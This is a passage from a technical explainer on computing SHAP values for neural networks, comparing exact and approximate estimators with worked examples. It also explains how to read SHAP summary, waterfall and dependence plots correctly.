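Many perceptrons use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, a little like a tree's leaves, and is linear within each. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and their borders depend on weighted sums of features. Computing SHAP values is difficult even for a single unit, because an algorithm has to work out which sets of features push the sum above zero, and counting such sets is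 a classic hard problem.

### What exact computation costs

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing exact SHAP values is intractable for several kinds of neural network, even when a single background row supplies all the hidden values. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute them for every such network in polynomial time. Marginal SHAP takes only polynomial time for tree ensembles that add up or average their trees' numerical outputs, but the same researchers proved that the problem is intractable for forests that classify by majority vote.

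The difficulty of computing exact SHAP values also depends on the network's shape. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied binarized networks, in which all weights and unit outputs are -1 or +1. For these networks, exact computation takes polynomial time if the number of units per layer has a fixed limit, but it remains hard if only the number of layers does. The result doesn't cover ordinary perceptrons, which have real-valued weights.

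These theorems concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this in an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each SHAP value. The algorithm starts with all feature sets in one group and passes intervals through the network's layers to find bounds on v(S) that hold for the whole group. Then it splits the group into the sets that contain a chosen feature and those that do not, and finds tighter bounds for each half. It stops splitting a group once the group's two bounds meet, so it can finish without evaluating every set individually.

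They compared it on small tabular networks, with 100 background rows, against the shap library's exact method, which evaluates every set of features. The table gives median times on one graphics processor. The last column shows the time until the upper and lower limits are each no farther from their midpoint than 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Every set | Verified SHAP, exact | Verified SHAP, within 10% |
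|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 16 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 25 s | 17 s |
| Default | 23 | out of memory | 133 s | 127 s |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 316 s | 81 s |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | out of memory | not reached | 49 s |
| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | not reached | 13 s |

A margin of 10% is loose for a model with 60 features, since many features may have SHAP values smaller than the margin, and the limits then don't determine even the sign. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the algorithm found no tight limits. The computing time also depends on the type of unit. Exact values for a Mushroom network with eight hidden units took 25 seconds with ReLU and 670 seconds with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

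Exact computation is therefore realistic for a few rows of a model with up to about 25 features. A summary plot usually needs hundreds or thousands of rows, so most analysts use an approximation.

### A network with one unit

A tiny network shows how the approximations differ. It has two features and one ReLU unit:

f = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ - 1)

The row to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 2. A single background row, (0, 0), gives an output of 0. If only x₁ is known, the input is (1, 0) and the output is 1. If only x₂ is known, the input is (0, 1) and the output is 0. The exact Shapley values are

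- x₁: ½ × [(1 - 0) + (2 - 0)] = 1.5
- x₂: ½ × [(0 - 0) + (2 - 1)] = 0.5

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling applies the order-by-order calculation that defines the Shapley value to a random sample of the feature orders. The analyst supplies the model, the row to explain, the background data and the number of orders to sample. The method returns each feature's average credit over those orders.

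Each order of d features takes d + 1 evaluations of v, and each evaluation runs the model once per background row. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one order takes 2,100 model runs, although later orders can reuse the first and last evaluations.

The error comes from choosing the orders at random and shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. In the one-unit network, for example, the order that starts with x₁ gives both inputs a credit of 1, while the order that starts with x₂ gives x₁ a credit of 2 and x₂ a credit of 0.

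Running each feature order forwards and then backwards reduces the error. If features interact only in pairs, the forward run assigns each interaction to one member of the pair and the backward run assigns it to the other. Averaging the two runs splits the interaction equally, exactly as the Shapley value does. Interactions among three or more features still leave some error.

If every step uses the same background rows, the estimates satisfy additivity even after a single feature ordering, and a feature that the network ignores gets a value of exactly zero.

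### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the SHAP values at once with a linear regression. Each data point is a set S of known features, with one predictor per feature (1 if known, 0 if hidden). The target is v(S), and the fitted coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved in 2017 that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression covers every set and uses the right weights. An equivalent result had been known in econometrics since 1988.

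With d features, of which N is the full set, the regression minimizes

$$\sum_{S\neq\varnothing,N}\pi(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

subject to the condition that the values φ add up to v(N) - v(∅). The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, and the condition takes their place. Very small and very large sets get the most weight. With ten features, a set with one member has a weight of 0.1, while a set with five members has a weight of about 0.0014.

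In the one-unit network, only the sets {x₁} and {x₂} remain, and each has a weight of ½. Their targets are 1 and 0, but the two coefficients must add up to 2. The best fit splits the missing 1 equally between them, which gives coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5.

Evaluating v for every set is rarely practical, so KernelSHAP evaluates it for a random sample of sets, drawn in proportion to their weights. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two refinements in the shap library. Paired sampling adds the complement of every set drawn, so each feature is known in half the sets and hidden in the other half. Sampling without replacement avoids repeats by including all the sets of a given size when the budget allows.

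The sampling error depends on how well a sum of separate feature effects can fit v. If the features do not interact, a modest sample gives exact values. Strong interactions leave large residuals, and the coefficients then vary with the sets drawn. The regression forces the values to satisfy additivity even when the sample is poor, and it can give a small non-zero value to a feature that the network ignores. The library's version can also apply a feature-selection step, controlled by the l1_reg option, that sets some values to zero. Analysts who want to plot all features should check this option.

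### DeepSHAP

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP only run the model, so they work for models of any kind. DeepSHAP uses the network's weights and is much faster. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares a row with a reference row and passes the difference in output back through the layers. In the version that uses DeepLIFT's rescale rule, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the row to explain and on one background row, and record the input and output of every unit in both runs.
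2. For each unit, divide the difference between its two outputs by the difference between its two inputs. This gives the slope of a straight line that stands in for the unit.
3. Work backwards from the output, multiplying slopes and weights along each connection and adding the results where connections meet, as in an ordinary gradient calculation.
4. Multiply the result for each feature by the difference between its two values.
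5. Repeat for every background row and average.

In the one-unit network, the sum inside the unit rises by 3, from -1 to 2, and the unit's output rises by 2, from 0 to 2, so the slope is 2/3. x₁ contributes 2 to the sum and x₂ contributes 1, so x₁ gets 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 and x₂ gets 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67.

These numbers differ from the exact ones because the straight line leaves out the threshold. On its own, x₂ has no effect on this network's output, and the exact value of 0.5 reflects that. The rescale rule uses only the two end points, not the input (0, 1), and divides the output in proportion to the contributions to the sum.

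DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) interprets it as an exact Shapley calculation for a unit whose inputs form groups. RevealCancel helps when contributions of opposite sign cancel. In this example, both contributions are positive, so it also gives 1.33 and 0.67.

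The 2017 version of DeepSHAP used the average of the data as its single reference row. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls this incorrect for non-linear models and uses a set of background rows instead. Suppose the one-unit network has two background rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their outputs are 0 and 2, so the base value is the average output, 1. The average row is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5. For the input (1, 1), contributions measured from the average row would add up to 1.5, although the output is 1 above the base value.

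DeepSHAP needs roughly one forward and one backward pass per background row, regardless of the number of features. In the published version of the 2021 paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) extended the method to chains of different models and reported that it was an order of magnitude faster than model-agnostic methods, with "equally salient" explanations. Equal salience is a weaker result than closeness to exact Shapley values. For a fixed background, DeepSHAP is deterministic, so repeated runs give the same values and extra computation does not bring them closer to the exact Shapley values.

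### Expected gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Expected gradients, the basis of the shap library's GradientExplainer, average gradients at points between the background rows and the row to explain. The method draws a random background row b and a random fraction α between 0 and 1, and computes the gradient at the point that lies α of the way from b to the row x. It multiplies each feature's gradient by the difference x_i - b_i. The average over many draws estimates

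$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\right]$$

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the one-unit network outputs 0 until α reaches 1/3. After that, the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Averaged over the whole path, the gradients are 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33 and 1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.67, the same values as with the rescale rule.

Expected gradients have two sources of error. Random draws add noise, which more draws reduce. The other error remains however many draws are used, because the method moves all the features gradually and together, whereas the Shapley value switches each feature from its background value to its actual value in one step. For the smooth function x₁²x₂, again with a background of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the exact values are 1/2 and 1/2, but expected gradients converge to 2/3 and 1/3.

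Sarpong and Commey note that the rescale rule agrees with gradients along the straight path between the two rows when the rows are very close together. For a single ReLU unit, the two methods always agree. In deeper networks they can differ, because the rescale rule multiplies together one average slope per unit, while expected gradients average the product of the slopes.

The table compares the results for the one-unit network.

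| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Permutation sampling, x₁ revealed first | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Permutation sampling, x₂ revealed first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, all sets | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP, rescale rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Expected gradients, many draws | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Expected gradients, one draw with α below 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected gradients, one draw with α above 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

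Four different pairs of values add up to the correct gap of 2. In the exact pair, x₁ counts three times as much as x₂, but with DeepSHAP it counts only twice as much. Passing the additivity check therefore does not show that the values are correct Shapley values.

### Newer estimators

Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2024, keeps KernelSHAP's regression but changes how it draws the sets. It first picks a set size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large sets more often. With ten features, it is almost three times as likely to pick a set of size one as a set of size five.

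The new probabilities are based on leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. With them, Musco and Witter proved an accuracy guarantee when the number of evaluations grows in proportion to n log n for n features, only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions. In tests on boosted trees, the method's error was about half that of the shap library's KernelSHAP.

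*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses the tree shortcut again. Its Tree MSR estimator evaluates v for a random sample of sets and trains boosted trees to predict v(S) from the list of known features. It then computes the trees' exact Shapley values, which is fast, and uses the trees' prediction errors to estimate a correction. To keep the correction unbiased, it trains ten ensembles and corrects each using sets held out from that ensemble's training. A version without held-out sets runs 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large.

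Amortized explainers do most of their computation once, during training, so that they can then explain each row quickly. FastSHAP, published in 2022, trains a second network that takes a row as input and outputs all its SHAP values in a single pass. The training objective is the KernelSHAP regression loss, averaged over many rows and random sets of features. This can reduce total computation for a service that explains millions of predictions. However, the second network introduces its own errors, which may be largest for unusual rows, and those rows often stand out in a summary plot.

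### Measured accuracy

Witter and colleagues compared the estimators on eight datasets, with a budget of 40 evaluations of v per feature. They explained a neural network on the datasets with fewer than 30 features and a random forest, whose exact values are easy to compute, on the others. In their main result, which combines both kinds of model, Tree MSR's average error is 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's and 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's.

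The models for four of the datasets were neural networks. Real Estate, one of the four, has so few features that the budget covers every set of features, and all the estimators were almost exact. The table shows the other three. Each number is the square root of the mean squared error that Witter and colleagues report, as a percentage of the overall size of the true SHAP values.

| Estimator | Adult | Forest Fires | Bike Sharing |
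|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 6.5% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| KernelSHAP | 4.0% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 2.3% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Tree MSR | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Errors of this size would be hard to see for a feature with large SHAP values. They matter more for features near the bottom of a plot, whose true values may be smaller than the error. The number of evaluations is also large for networks this small. The Adult data has 12 features and therefore 4,096 feature sets, of which the estimators evaluated 480, so exact values would have taken less than nine times as many evaluations.

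Tree MSR's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Boetius and colleagues tested the estimators on other tabular networks, including some with more than 20 features, and computed the exact values with their own algorithm. They confirmed that Leverage SHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP, but Tree MSR's accuracy varied greatly between datasets because it depends on how well trees can approximate the network from a limited sample. With few evaluations, Tree MSR can do worse than KernelSHAP, so Leverage SHAP is the safer choice.

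Both accuracy comparisons used a single background row, so the errors do not include the effect of choosing a background sample. Neither covered DeepSHAP or expected gradients, so analysts who use either method have to measure its error on their own network.

### Practical choices

Networks usually train on scaled features, for example after subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not change the SHAP values if the background rows and the explained rows are scaled the same way, but a common mistake is to scale only one of them. After this kind of scaling, a reference row of zeros is the average row, so it has the problem described above for DeepSHAP.

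Non-linear scaling, such as taking the logarithm of income, also leaves exact SHAP values unchanged. It changes expected gradients, however, because a straight path in log income is a curved path in income. If preprocessing mixes several features into one, as principal component analysis does, it is safest to include the preprocessing in the model function. KernelSHAP or permutation sampling can then compute SHAP values for the original features.

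A network usually receives a category such as job type as a set of one-hot columns, where the column for the person's job is 1 and the others are 0. An estimator that treats each column as a separate feature will create impossible rows. If the explained person is a nurse and the background person is a teacher, some rows have a 1 in both columns and others have a 1 in neither. The SHAP values then depend on the network's output for people with two jobs or none, which were absent from its training data.

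With KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, the analyst can avoid this by passing the original category to the model function and having the function convert it to columns. The category then counts as one feature, which also reduces the number of sets. DeepSHAP and expected gradients work on the columns, and expected gradients also use points where a person is partly a nurse and partly a teacher. Adding up the columns' SHAP values gives one number per category and preserves additivity, but that number is generally not the Shapley value of the category as a single feature.

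The number of model runs is the number of rows to explain times the evaluations of v per row times the number of background rows. A plot of 1,000 rows from a model with 20 features, with 800 evaluations per row and 100 background rows, takes 80 million runs. A small perceptron can process these in large batches. DeepSHAP would compare 100,000 pairs of rows instead. Using fewer background rows saves time but adds noise to v that evaluating more sets of features does not remove.

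To check convergence, an analyst can run the estimator twice on the same rows with different random seeds. If the random errors of the two runs are independent, the typical difference between their SHAP values, divided by √2, estimates the random error of one run. If this error is too large compared with the differences that matter in the plot, the analyst should increase the number of evaluations and repeat the check. Random error also inflates mean absolute SHAP, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel once absolute values are taken. This can make weak features look more important than they are.

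Repeated runs do not measure the systematic error of DeepSHAP or expected gradients. The best check for these methods is to compare their results with exact SHAP values for perhaps 20 rows, computed with the same background data. With up to about 15 features, it is easy to get exact values by evaluating every subset of features. With more features, a long run of Leverage SHAP or permutation sampling can serve as the reference instead, once two such runs agree.

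The additivity check can still find certain faults. It tests whether the SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data. With expected gradients, a mismatch suggests that too few samples were drawn. With DeepSHAP, it usually means that the software doesn't handle one of the layers correctly. KernelSHAP forces the sum to match, so the check can reveal only a setup mistake, such as explaining the log-odds and comparing the sum with a probability.

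## How a summary plot is drawn, and what position, sign and colour mean

All the methods described so far produce a matrix of SHAP values, with one row per explained case and one column per feature. A summary plot combines this matrix with a matrix of feature values of the same shape. Each pair of matching entries becomes one dot, whose horizontal position shows the SHAP value and whose colour shows the feature value.

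### From two matrices to a chart

The ten people in the earlier example are enough for a small plot. These are their feature values and marginal SHAP values:

| Number of people | A (over 60) | B (high blood pressure) | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | -13 | -8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | -23 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | -18 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 12 |

Each feature's column becomes a horizontal row of ten dots, blue for a feature value of 0 and red for 1. A's row has one blue dot at -23, four blue dots at -13, one red dot at 7 and four red dots at 17. B's row has one blue dot at -18, four blue dots at -8, one red dot at 2 and four red dots at 12. A vertical line marks zero.

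Dots with similar SHAP values would cover one another, so the shap library stacks them. It divides the distance between a row's leftmost and rightmost dots into 100 intervals and places the dots in each interval alternately above and below the middle of the row. It then scales each row separately so that the row's tallest stack fits. A thick part of a row means that many cases have similar SHAP values, but a single dot's height has no meaning. Because of the separate scaling, readers can compare thickness only within a row.

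In this example, each feature's SHAP values average zero. This is always true of exact marginal or conditional SHAP values when the explained cases are also the reference data, so a few dots far to the right are balanced by many dots slightly to the left. Path-dependent values need not average zero. For example, with the tree that tests A first, A's path-dependent values for the ten people average 3.

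### Which features appear, and in what order

The library puts the feature with the largest mean absolute SHAP value at the top. In the example, A's mean is (4 × 13 + 23 + 7 + 4 × 17) / 10 = 15 and B's is 10, so A goes at the top. A bar chart of feature importance usually shows only these means.

SHAP's *beeswarm plot* guide notes that ordering features by mean absolute SHAP value favours broad effects over rare, strong ones, and offers the maximum absolute value as an alternative. Suppose a model for 1,000 patients gives age a SHAP value of either 0.3 or -0.3 for every patient. A rare disease, which ten of the patients have, adds 5 to the model's output. SHAP values are measured from the average output, so the disease feature gets 4.95 for those ten patients and -0.05 for the other 990. The disease therefore ranks below age by mean absolute value (0.099 against 0.3) but above it by maximum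 absolute value (4.95 against 0.3).

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Maximum absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rare disease | 0.099 | 4.95 |

The disease replaces age as the top feature when features are ranked by the maximum instead of the mean. But the maximum depends on one case, so a single data error can move a feature to the top.

The current function draws ten rows by default. If the model has more than ten features, the first nine rows show individual features and the tenth sums the rest. For a model with 79 features, the last row combines 70. Positive and negative values can cancel in that sum, and colour has no clear meaning in that row. Since version 0.47, SHAP has let users leave it out. The older summary_plot function shows up to 20 features, so two charts of the same values can differ in length.

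With many features, the rare disease in the example could easily be left off the plot. An analyst who cares about rare, strong effects should therefore draw the plot in both orders or show more rows.

### What the colours mean

Blue stands for a low feature value, red for a high one and purple for values in between. Each feature has its own scale, so the same red could mean an age of 75 in one row and an income of $200,000 in another.

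The ends of the colour scale are normally the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles, and the library gives everything beyond them the end colours. For example, if the 95th percentile of systolic blood pressure is 180, readings of 180 and 240 are the same red. This keeps a few extreme values from pushing all the others into one shade. If the two percentiles are equal, the library uses the 1st and 99th instead, and if those are also equal, it uses the minimum and maximum. A yes/no feature that is "yes" for only 2% of cases therefore still has both colours.

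The Python package shapiq, which adapted the plot from SHAP's code, instead runs the colour scale from the minimum to the maximum value, as does an R interaction plot described in shapviz's *SHAP Interaction Plot* documentation. On such a scale, one age mistyped as 999 would make every correct age appear blue.

The shap library draws missing values as grey dots. A column of text, such as job titles, becomes an entirely grey row because the library can't convert the text to numbers. If the analyst has already coded the jobs as 1 to 8, the dots get colours, but red only means a job with a high code. shapviz converts non-numeric features to numbers itself.

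The colour bar is labelled only "low" and "high", so the caption has to state which value is which, even for a feature with two values. In SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* guide, for example, the explanation of the sex feature reads "blue will mean male (or female?)".

Most confusingly, other SHAP charts use the same two colours for something else. A waterfall plot explains one prediction by starting at the base value and adding one bar per feature until it reaches the model's output. A force plot arranges the same contributions along a single line. In both, red marks a positive SHAP value and blue a negative one, whatever the feature's own value.

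| Chart | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Summary plot | High feature value | Low feature value |
| Waterfall plot | Positive SHAP value | Negative SHAP value |
| Force plot | Positive SHAP value | Negative SHAP value |
| Dependence plot coloured by a second feature | High value of the second feature | Low value of the second feature |

Colour shows the feature's value in a summary plot but the sign of its SHAP value in a waterfall plot. If a low level of a blood protein raises a patient's predicted risk, the patient's dot in the summary plot is blue and lies on the right, while the bar for the same SHAP value in the waterfall plot is red. Papers often print the two charts close together. *Using machine learning for predicting cancer-specific mortality in bladder cancer patients* (2025), for example, follows a summary plot with waterfall and force plots in which red marks features that push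 the prediction towards death and blue marks those that push it towards survival. A reader who applies that meaning to the summary plot will wrongly assume that every red dot shows an increase in predicted risk.

### A sign is not a slope

A positive SHAP value does not mean that a higher feature value would move the prediction up further.

A linear model shows the difference, because each marginal SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. If the coefficient is -2 and the feature is one unit below its average, the SHAP value is -2 × -1 = +2. Raising the feature by one unit would still lower the prediction by 2 and bring the SHAP value down to zero.

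A reader needs both position and colour to see the direction of an effect. Blue dots on the right of a feature's row and red dots on the left mean that higher values go with lower predictions. The age row shows the opposite pattern in the SHAP documentation's income example, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Blue dots for young people lie on the left, so the model gives younger people a lower chance of a high income.

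A single prediction does not show such a pattern. SHAP's *waterfall plot* guide shows a person in the same income data whose capital gain of $2,174 strongly reduces the predicted chance of a high income. That SHAP value gives no information about what the model would predict for a gain of $500 or $20,000, so it does not show that capital gains in general lower the prediction or that a smaller gain would be better. A plot of the whole dataset shows only that small gains lower the prediction more than no gain does.

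### Which output, and in which units

The sign also depends on which output the analyst explains. For a two-class random forest from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, TreeExplainer returns one set of SHAP values for each class. The two predicted probabilities add up to 1, so the values in the two sets are equal in size and opposite in sign. If a feature adds 0.08 to the predicted probability of death, it subtracts 0.08 from that of survival.

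Plotting the wrong class therefore only reverses left and right. The row order, colours and mean absolute values stay the same, which makes the mistake hard to notice. A simple check is to add one case's SHAP values to the base value. The sum should equal the predicted probability of the class named in the caption.

Old code often causes errors here. Before version 0.45, SHAP returned a list with one array per class, and `shap_values[1]` selected the second class. SHAP now returns a single array with the class as its last dimension, so the same expression selects the second explained case. `shap_values[:, :, 1]` now selects the second class.

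A two-class XGBoost classifier has only one set of SHAP values, in log-odds by default, so equal distances in the plot do not mean equal changes in probability. Adding one unit of log-odds always multiplies the odds, p/(1-p), by about 2.72, but it raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 (23 percentage points) and a probability of 0.953 only to 0.982 (about 3 points). Converting a SHAP value in log-odds into a change in probability therefore requires knowing the starting probability.

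Zero also means different things on the two charts. On a summary plot, a feature with a SHAP value of zero does not move the prediction from the base value. A waterfall plot's axis shows the model's output, so if the output is in log-odds, a total below zero means a probability below 0.5. Suppose the base value is -2, a probability of 0.12, and a patient's SHAP values are all positive and add up to 1. The total is -1, and the predicted probability is still only 0.27.

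The bladder cancer study shows how easily these quantities get mixed up. It reports "SHAP values" of -0.821 and 1.027 for two patients, with predicted mortality rates of 0.31 and 0.74. Converting -0.821 and 1.027 from log-odds to probabilities gives 0.31 and 0.74, so they are the model's total outputs for the two patients, including the base value, and not the SHAP values of any feature.

An analyst who wants distances in percentage points can have the library explain the probability directly, if the model and settings allow it. This changes the plot and may change the order of the features. The axis label "SHAP value" does not identify the scale, so the caption should give the output, the class and the units.

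### Reading a plot of mortality risk

In 2019 Lundberg and colleagues published a summary plot of mortality risk for 14,407 people and 79 features. The data come from a US health survey that examined people between 1971 and 1974 and followed them until 1992, by which time 4,785 of them had died. The model is a boosted ensemble of 6,765 trees, each with a depth of up to 4.

The model outputs the logarithm of the hazard (the rate at which people die at any given time) relative to a reference rate. A SHAP value of 0.69 doubles the predicted hazard, and one of -0.69 halves it. In the caption of a similar plot from 2018, the scale is labelled "log odds", but this type of model, a Cox proportional hazards model, predicts hazards.

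The earlier plot, by Lundberg and colleagues, covers 9,932 people from the same survey and only 14 features. Age is in the top row. Its dots change smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, so predicted risk rises steadily with age. The row is thick where many people have similar ages. Systolic blood pressure, by contrast, makes little difference to predicted risk for most people, and only a minority with high readings lie far to the right.

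The 2018 plot may exaggerate the influence of features with many distinct values, as can happen in random forests, because Lundberg and colleagues explained the same 9,932 people they used to train the final model. The effect should be smaller here than in a random forest of fully grown trees, because each tree has a depth of at most 3 and makes only a tiny correction.

In the larger plot, the row for sex has men in blue on the right and women in red on the left. Women are red only because the data code them with the higher number. Men always have the higher predicted risk, but the dots for each sex are spread out because the model's estimate of the difference depends on other features.

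Many medical tests have rows with long tails to the right. Most people have normal results, and their dots cluster near zero. A few people have abnormal results that raise their predicted risk a lot. These tests have low mean absolute SHAP values, so they look unimportant in a bar chart, although for some people they affect the prediction more than almost any other feature.

Lundberg and colleagues noticed that rare effects in this plot always stretch to the right. They concluded that there are many ways for people with abnormal measurements to die unusually early, but few ways for them to live unusually long. Part of this asymmetry arises because the base value is an average over mostly normal results, so a normal result can't lie far to the left, however much it protects people. In the rare disease example, being healthy had a SHAP value of only -0.05, while being ill had a value of 4.95.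 But a rare and strongly protective measurement could produce a long left tail, and the plot has none. The conclusion therefore holds for rare measurements in this model, but the plot can't show how much people benefit from having normal results.

### What the plot leaves unclear

A row is easiest to read when its dots change smoothly from one colour to the other. But in many rows, red and blue dots lie on the same side of zero. Two small models show that this can have quite different causes.

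In the first model, the output is x², and x takes the values -1, 0 and 1 equally often. The average output is 2/3, so the SHAP value of x is 1/3 when x is -1 or 1, and -2/3 when x is 0. The blue dots (-1) and red dots (1) therefore lie together on the right, and the purple dots (0) lie on the left. The model has no other feature, so the mixture of blue and red comes entirely from the shape of x².

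In the second model, the output is x times z, where the two features are independent and each is equally often -1 and 1. The SHAP value of x is half the product, so it is 1/2 when the features match and -1/2 when they differ. Red and blue dots appear in equal numbers on both sides of zero. Here the colours mix because x and z interact, since the effect of x depends entirely on z.

Authors often attribute a row of mixed colours only to interactions. One diabetes example explains an evenly mixed row by interactions with other variables. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) reports mixed patterns for several comorbidity and administrative features and gives interactions and correlated patient profiles as the likely cause. These explanations are reasonable, but a summary plot alone can't rule out a curved effect.

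Dots can also hide one another. With 14,407 people and 100 intervals, an average stack has 144 dots, and at the default size only a handful fit without overlapping. The library draws coloured dots in random order, so the visible ones are a fair sample, but a rare colour can be hidden completely. It draws the grey dots for missing values first, so coloured dots can cover them. Making the dots partly transparent or plotting a random sample of a few hundred cases can make a dense row easier to read.

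The library can also replace the dots with violins, smooth shapes whose thickness shows how common each SHAP value is. In the standard version, the colour shows the average feature value at each position, so an equal mixture of red and blue looks the same purple as a group of people who all have middling values. The layered violin version stacks a separate shape for each range of feature values. Red is always on the outside because the library adds the highest values last.

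The summary plot also doesn't link the dots that belong to one person. A reader can see that some people have high SHAP values for age and some have high values for blood pressure, but not whether they are the same people. In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues addressed this with a different chart of 2,000 people from the census income data. They placed people with similar SHAP values next to each other and stacked each person's positive and negative values. The chart showed distinct groups of people whose predicted incomes were high or low for similar reasons.

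### Dependence plots

The simplest way to find out why a row has mixed colours is to plot the feature on its own. A dependence plot, which newer versions of the library call a scatter plot, has the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis, with one dot per case. For the model x², the dots form a curve that falls from 1/3 to -2/3 and rises again. For the model x times z, the dots at each value of x form two groups, one at 1/2 and one at -1/2, and colouring the dots by z gives each of these two groups its own colour.

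An older chart, the partial dependence plot, uses a single line to show the model's average output at each value of a feature. For x times z, that line is flat at zero, as it would be if the model did not use x. A SHAP dependence plot shows each case as its own point, so the two groups remain visible.

The mortality model is a more realistic example. Lundberg and colleagues found that the SHAP value for a systolic blood pressure of 180 varies widely among the many people with that reading. Colouring the dots by age shows that high blood pressure raises the predicted risk more in younger people. In the 2018 paper, they suggested that this is because high blood pressure is less surprising in old age and may need time to cause fatal complications. The dependence plot doesn't directly support either explanation, because it shows only how the model combines age and blood pressure.

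A second model in the same 2019 paper predicts whether patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure within four years. Its dependence plot shows the risk starting to rise at a systolic pressure of about 125. The summary plot would show only that red dots lie further right than blue ones, not the pressure at which the risk starts to rise.

The library can choose the second feature automatically, using a quick approximation to find the one that seems to interact most strongly with the feature on the horizontal axis. It also adds a light histogram of that feature's values, which shows where a curve is based on only a few cases, and marks missing values with grey ticks at the side.

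SHAP's documentation describes vertical spread in these plots as the result of interactions. For exact marginal SHAP this is correct, because in a model without interactions, cases with the same feature value always have the same SHAP value. With other versions, correlation can also produce spread. Suppose a model for the ten people outputs 10A + 10B, which has no interaction, and a single tree computes it by testing A first and then B. The SHAP value of high blood pressure is as follows:

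| Version | Person aged 60 or under | Person over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional SHAP | 8 | 5 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 6.5 | 3.5 |

An analyst who sees spread in a path-dependent plot should therefore recompute the SHAP values with background data before concluding that the model contains an interaction. In a neural network's plot, random error from a sampling method can also cause spread.

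### SHAP interaction values

A dependence plot shows that a feature's effect varies, but the SHAP value still combines the feature's own effect with its share of every interaction. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For two features i and j, they measure how much the effect of i changes when j becomes known, and average this over the sets of other known features. With d features in total, the definition by Lundberg and colleagues is equivalent to

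$$\Phi_{ij}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{S}\binom{d-2}{s}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

Here S runs over all sets of features that contain neither i nor j, and s is the number of features in S. The factor of ½ splits the interaction equally between the two features, so Φᵢⱼ = Φⱼᵢ. A feature's main effect is its SHAP value minus its shares of all interactions.

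For the person in the ten-person example with A = 1 and B = 1, the marginal outputs were 31 with nothing known, 40 with only A known, 35 with only B known and 60 with both. Each feature's share of the interaction is ½ × (60 - 40 - 35 + 31) = 8. The main effects are therefore 17 - 8 = 9 for A and 12 - 8 = 4 for B. The same calculation for everyone gives

| Person | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Each feature's share of the interaction | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
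|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | -21 | -16 | 8 | -13 | -8 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | -21 | 4 | -2 | -23 | 2 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 9 | -16 | -2 | 7 | -18 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 12 |

High blood pressure has a main effect of 4 for all five people who have it, whatever their age. Its SHAP values of 2 and 12 differ only because of the interaction. In this example, a dependence plot of main effects therefore has no vertical spread. With more features, interactions among three or more of them can leave some spread.

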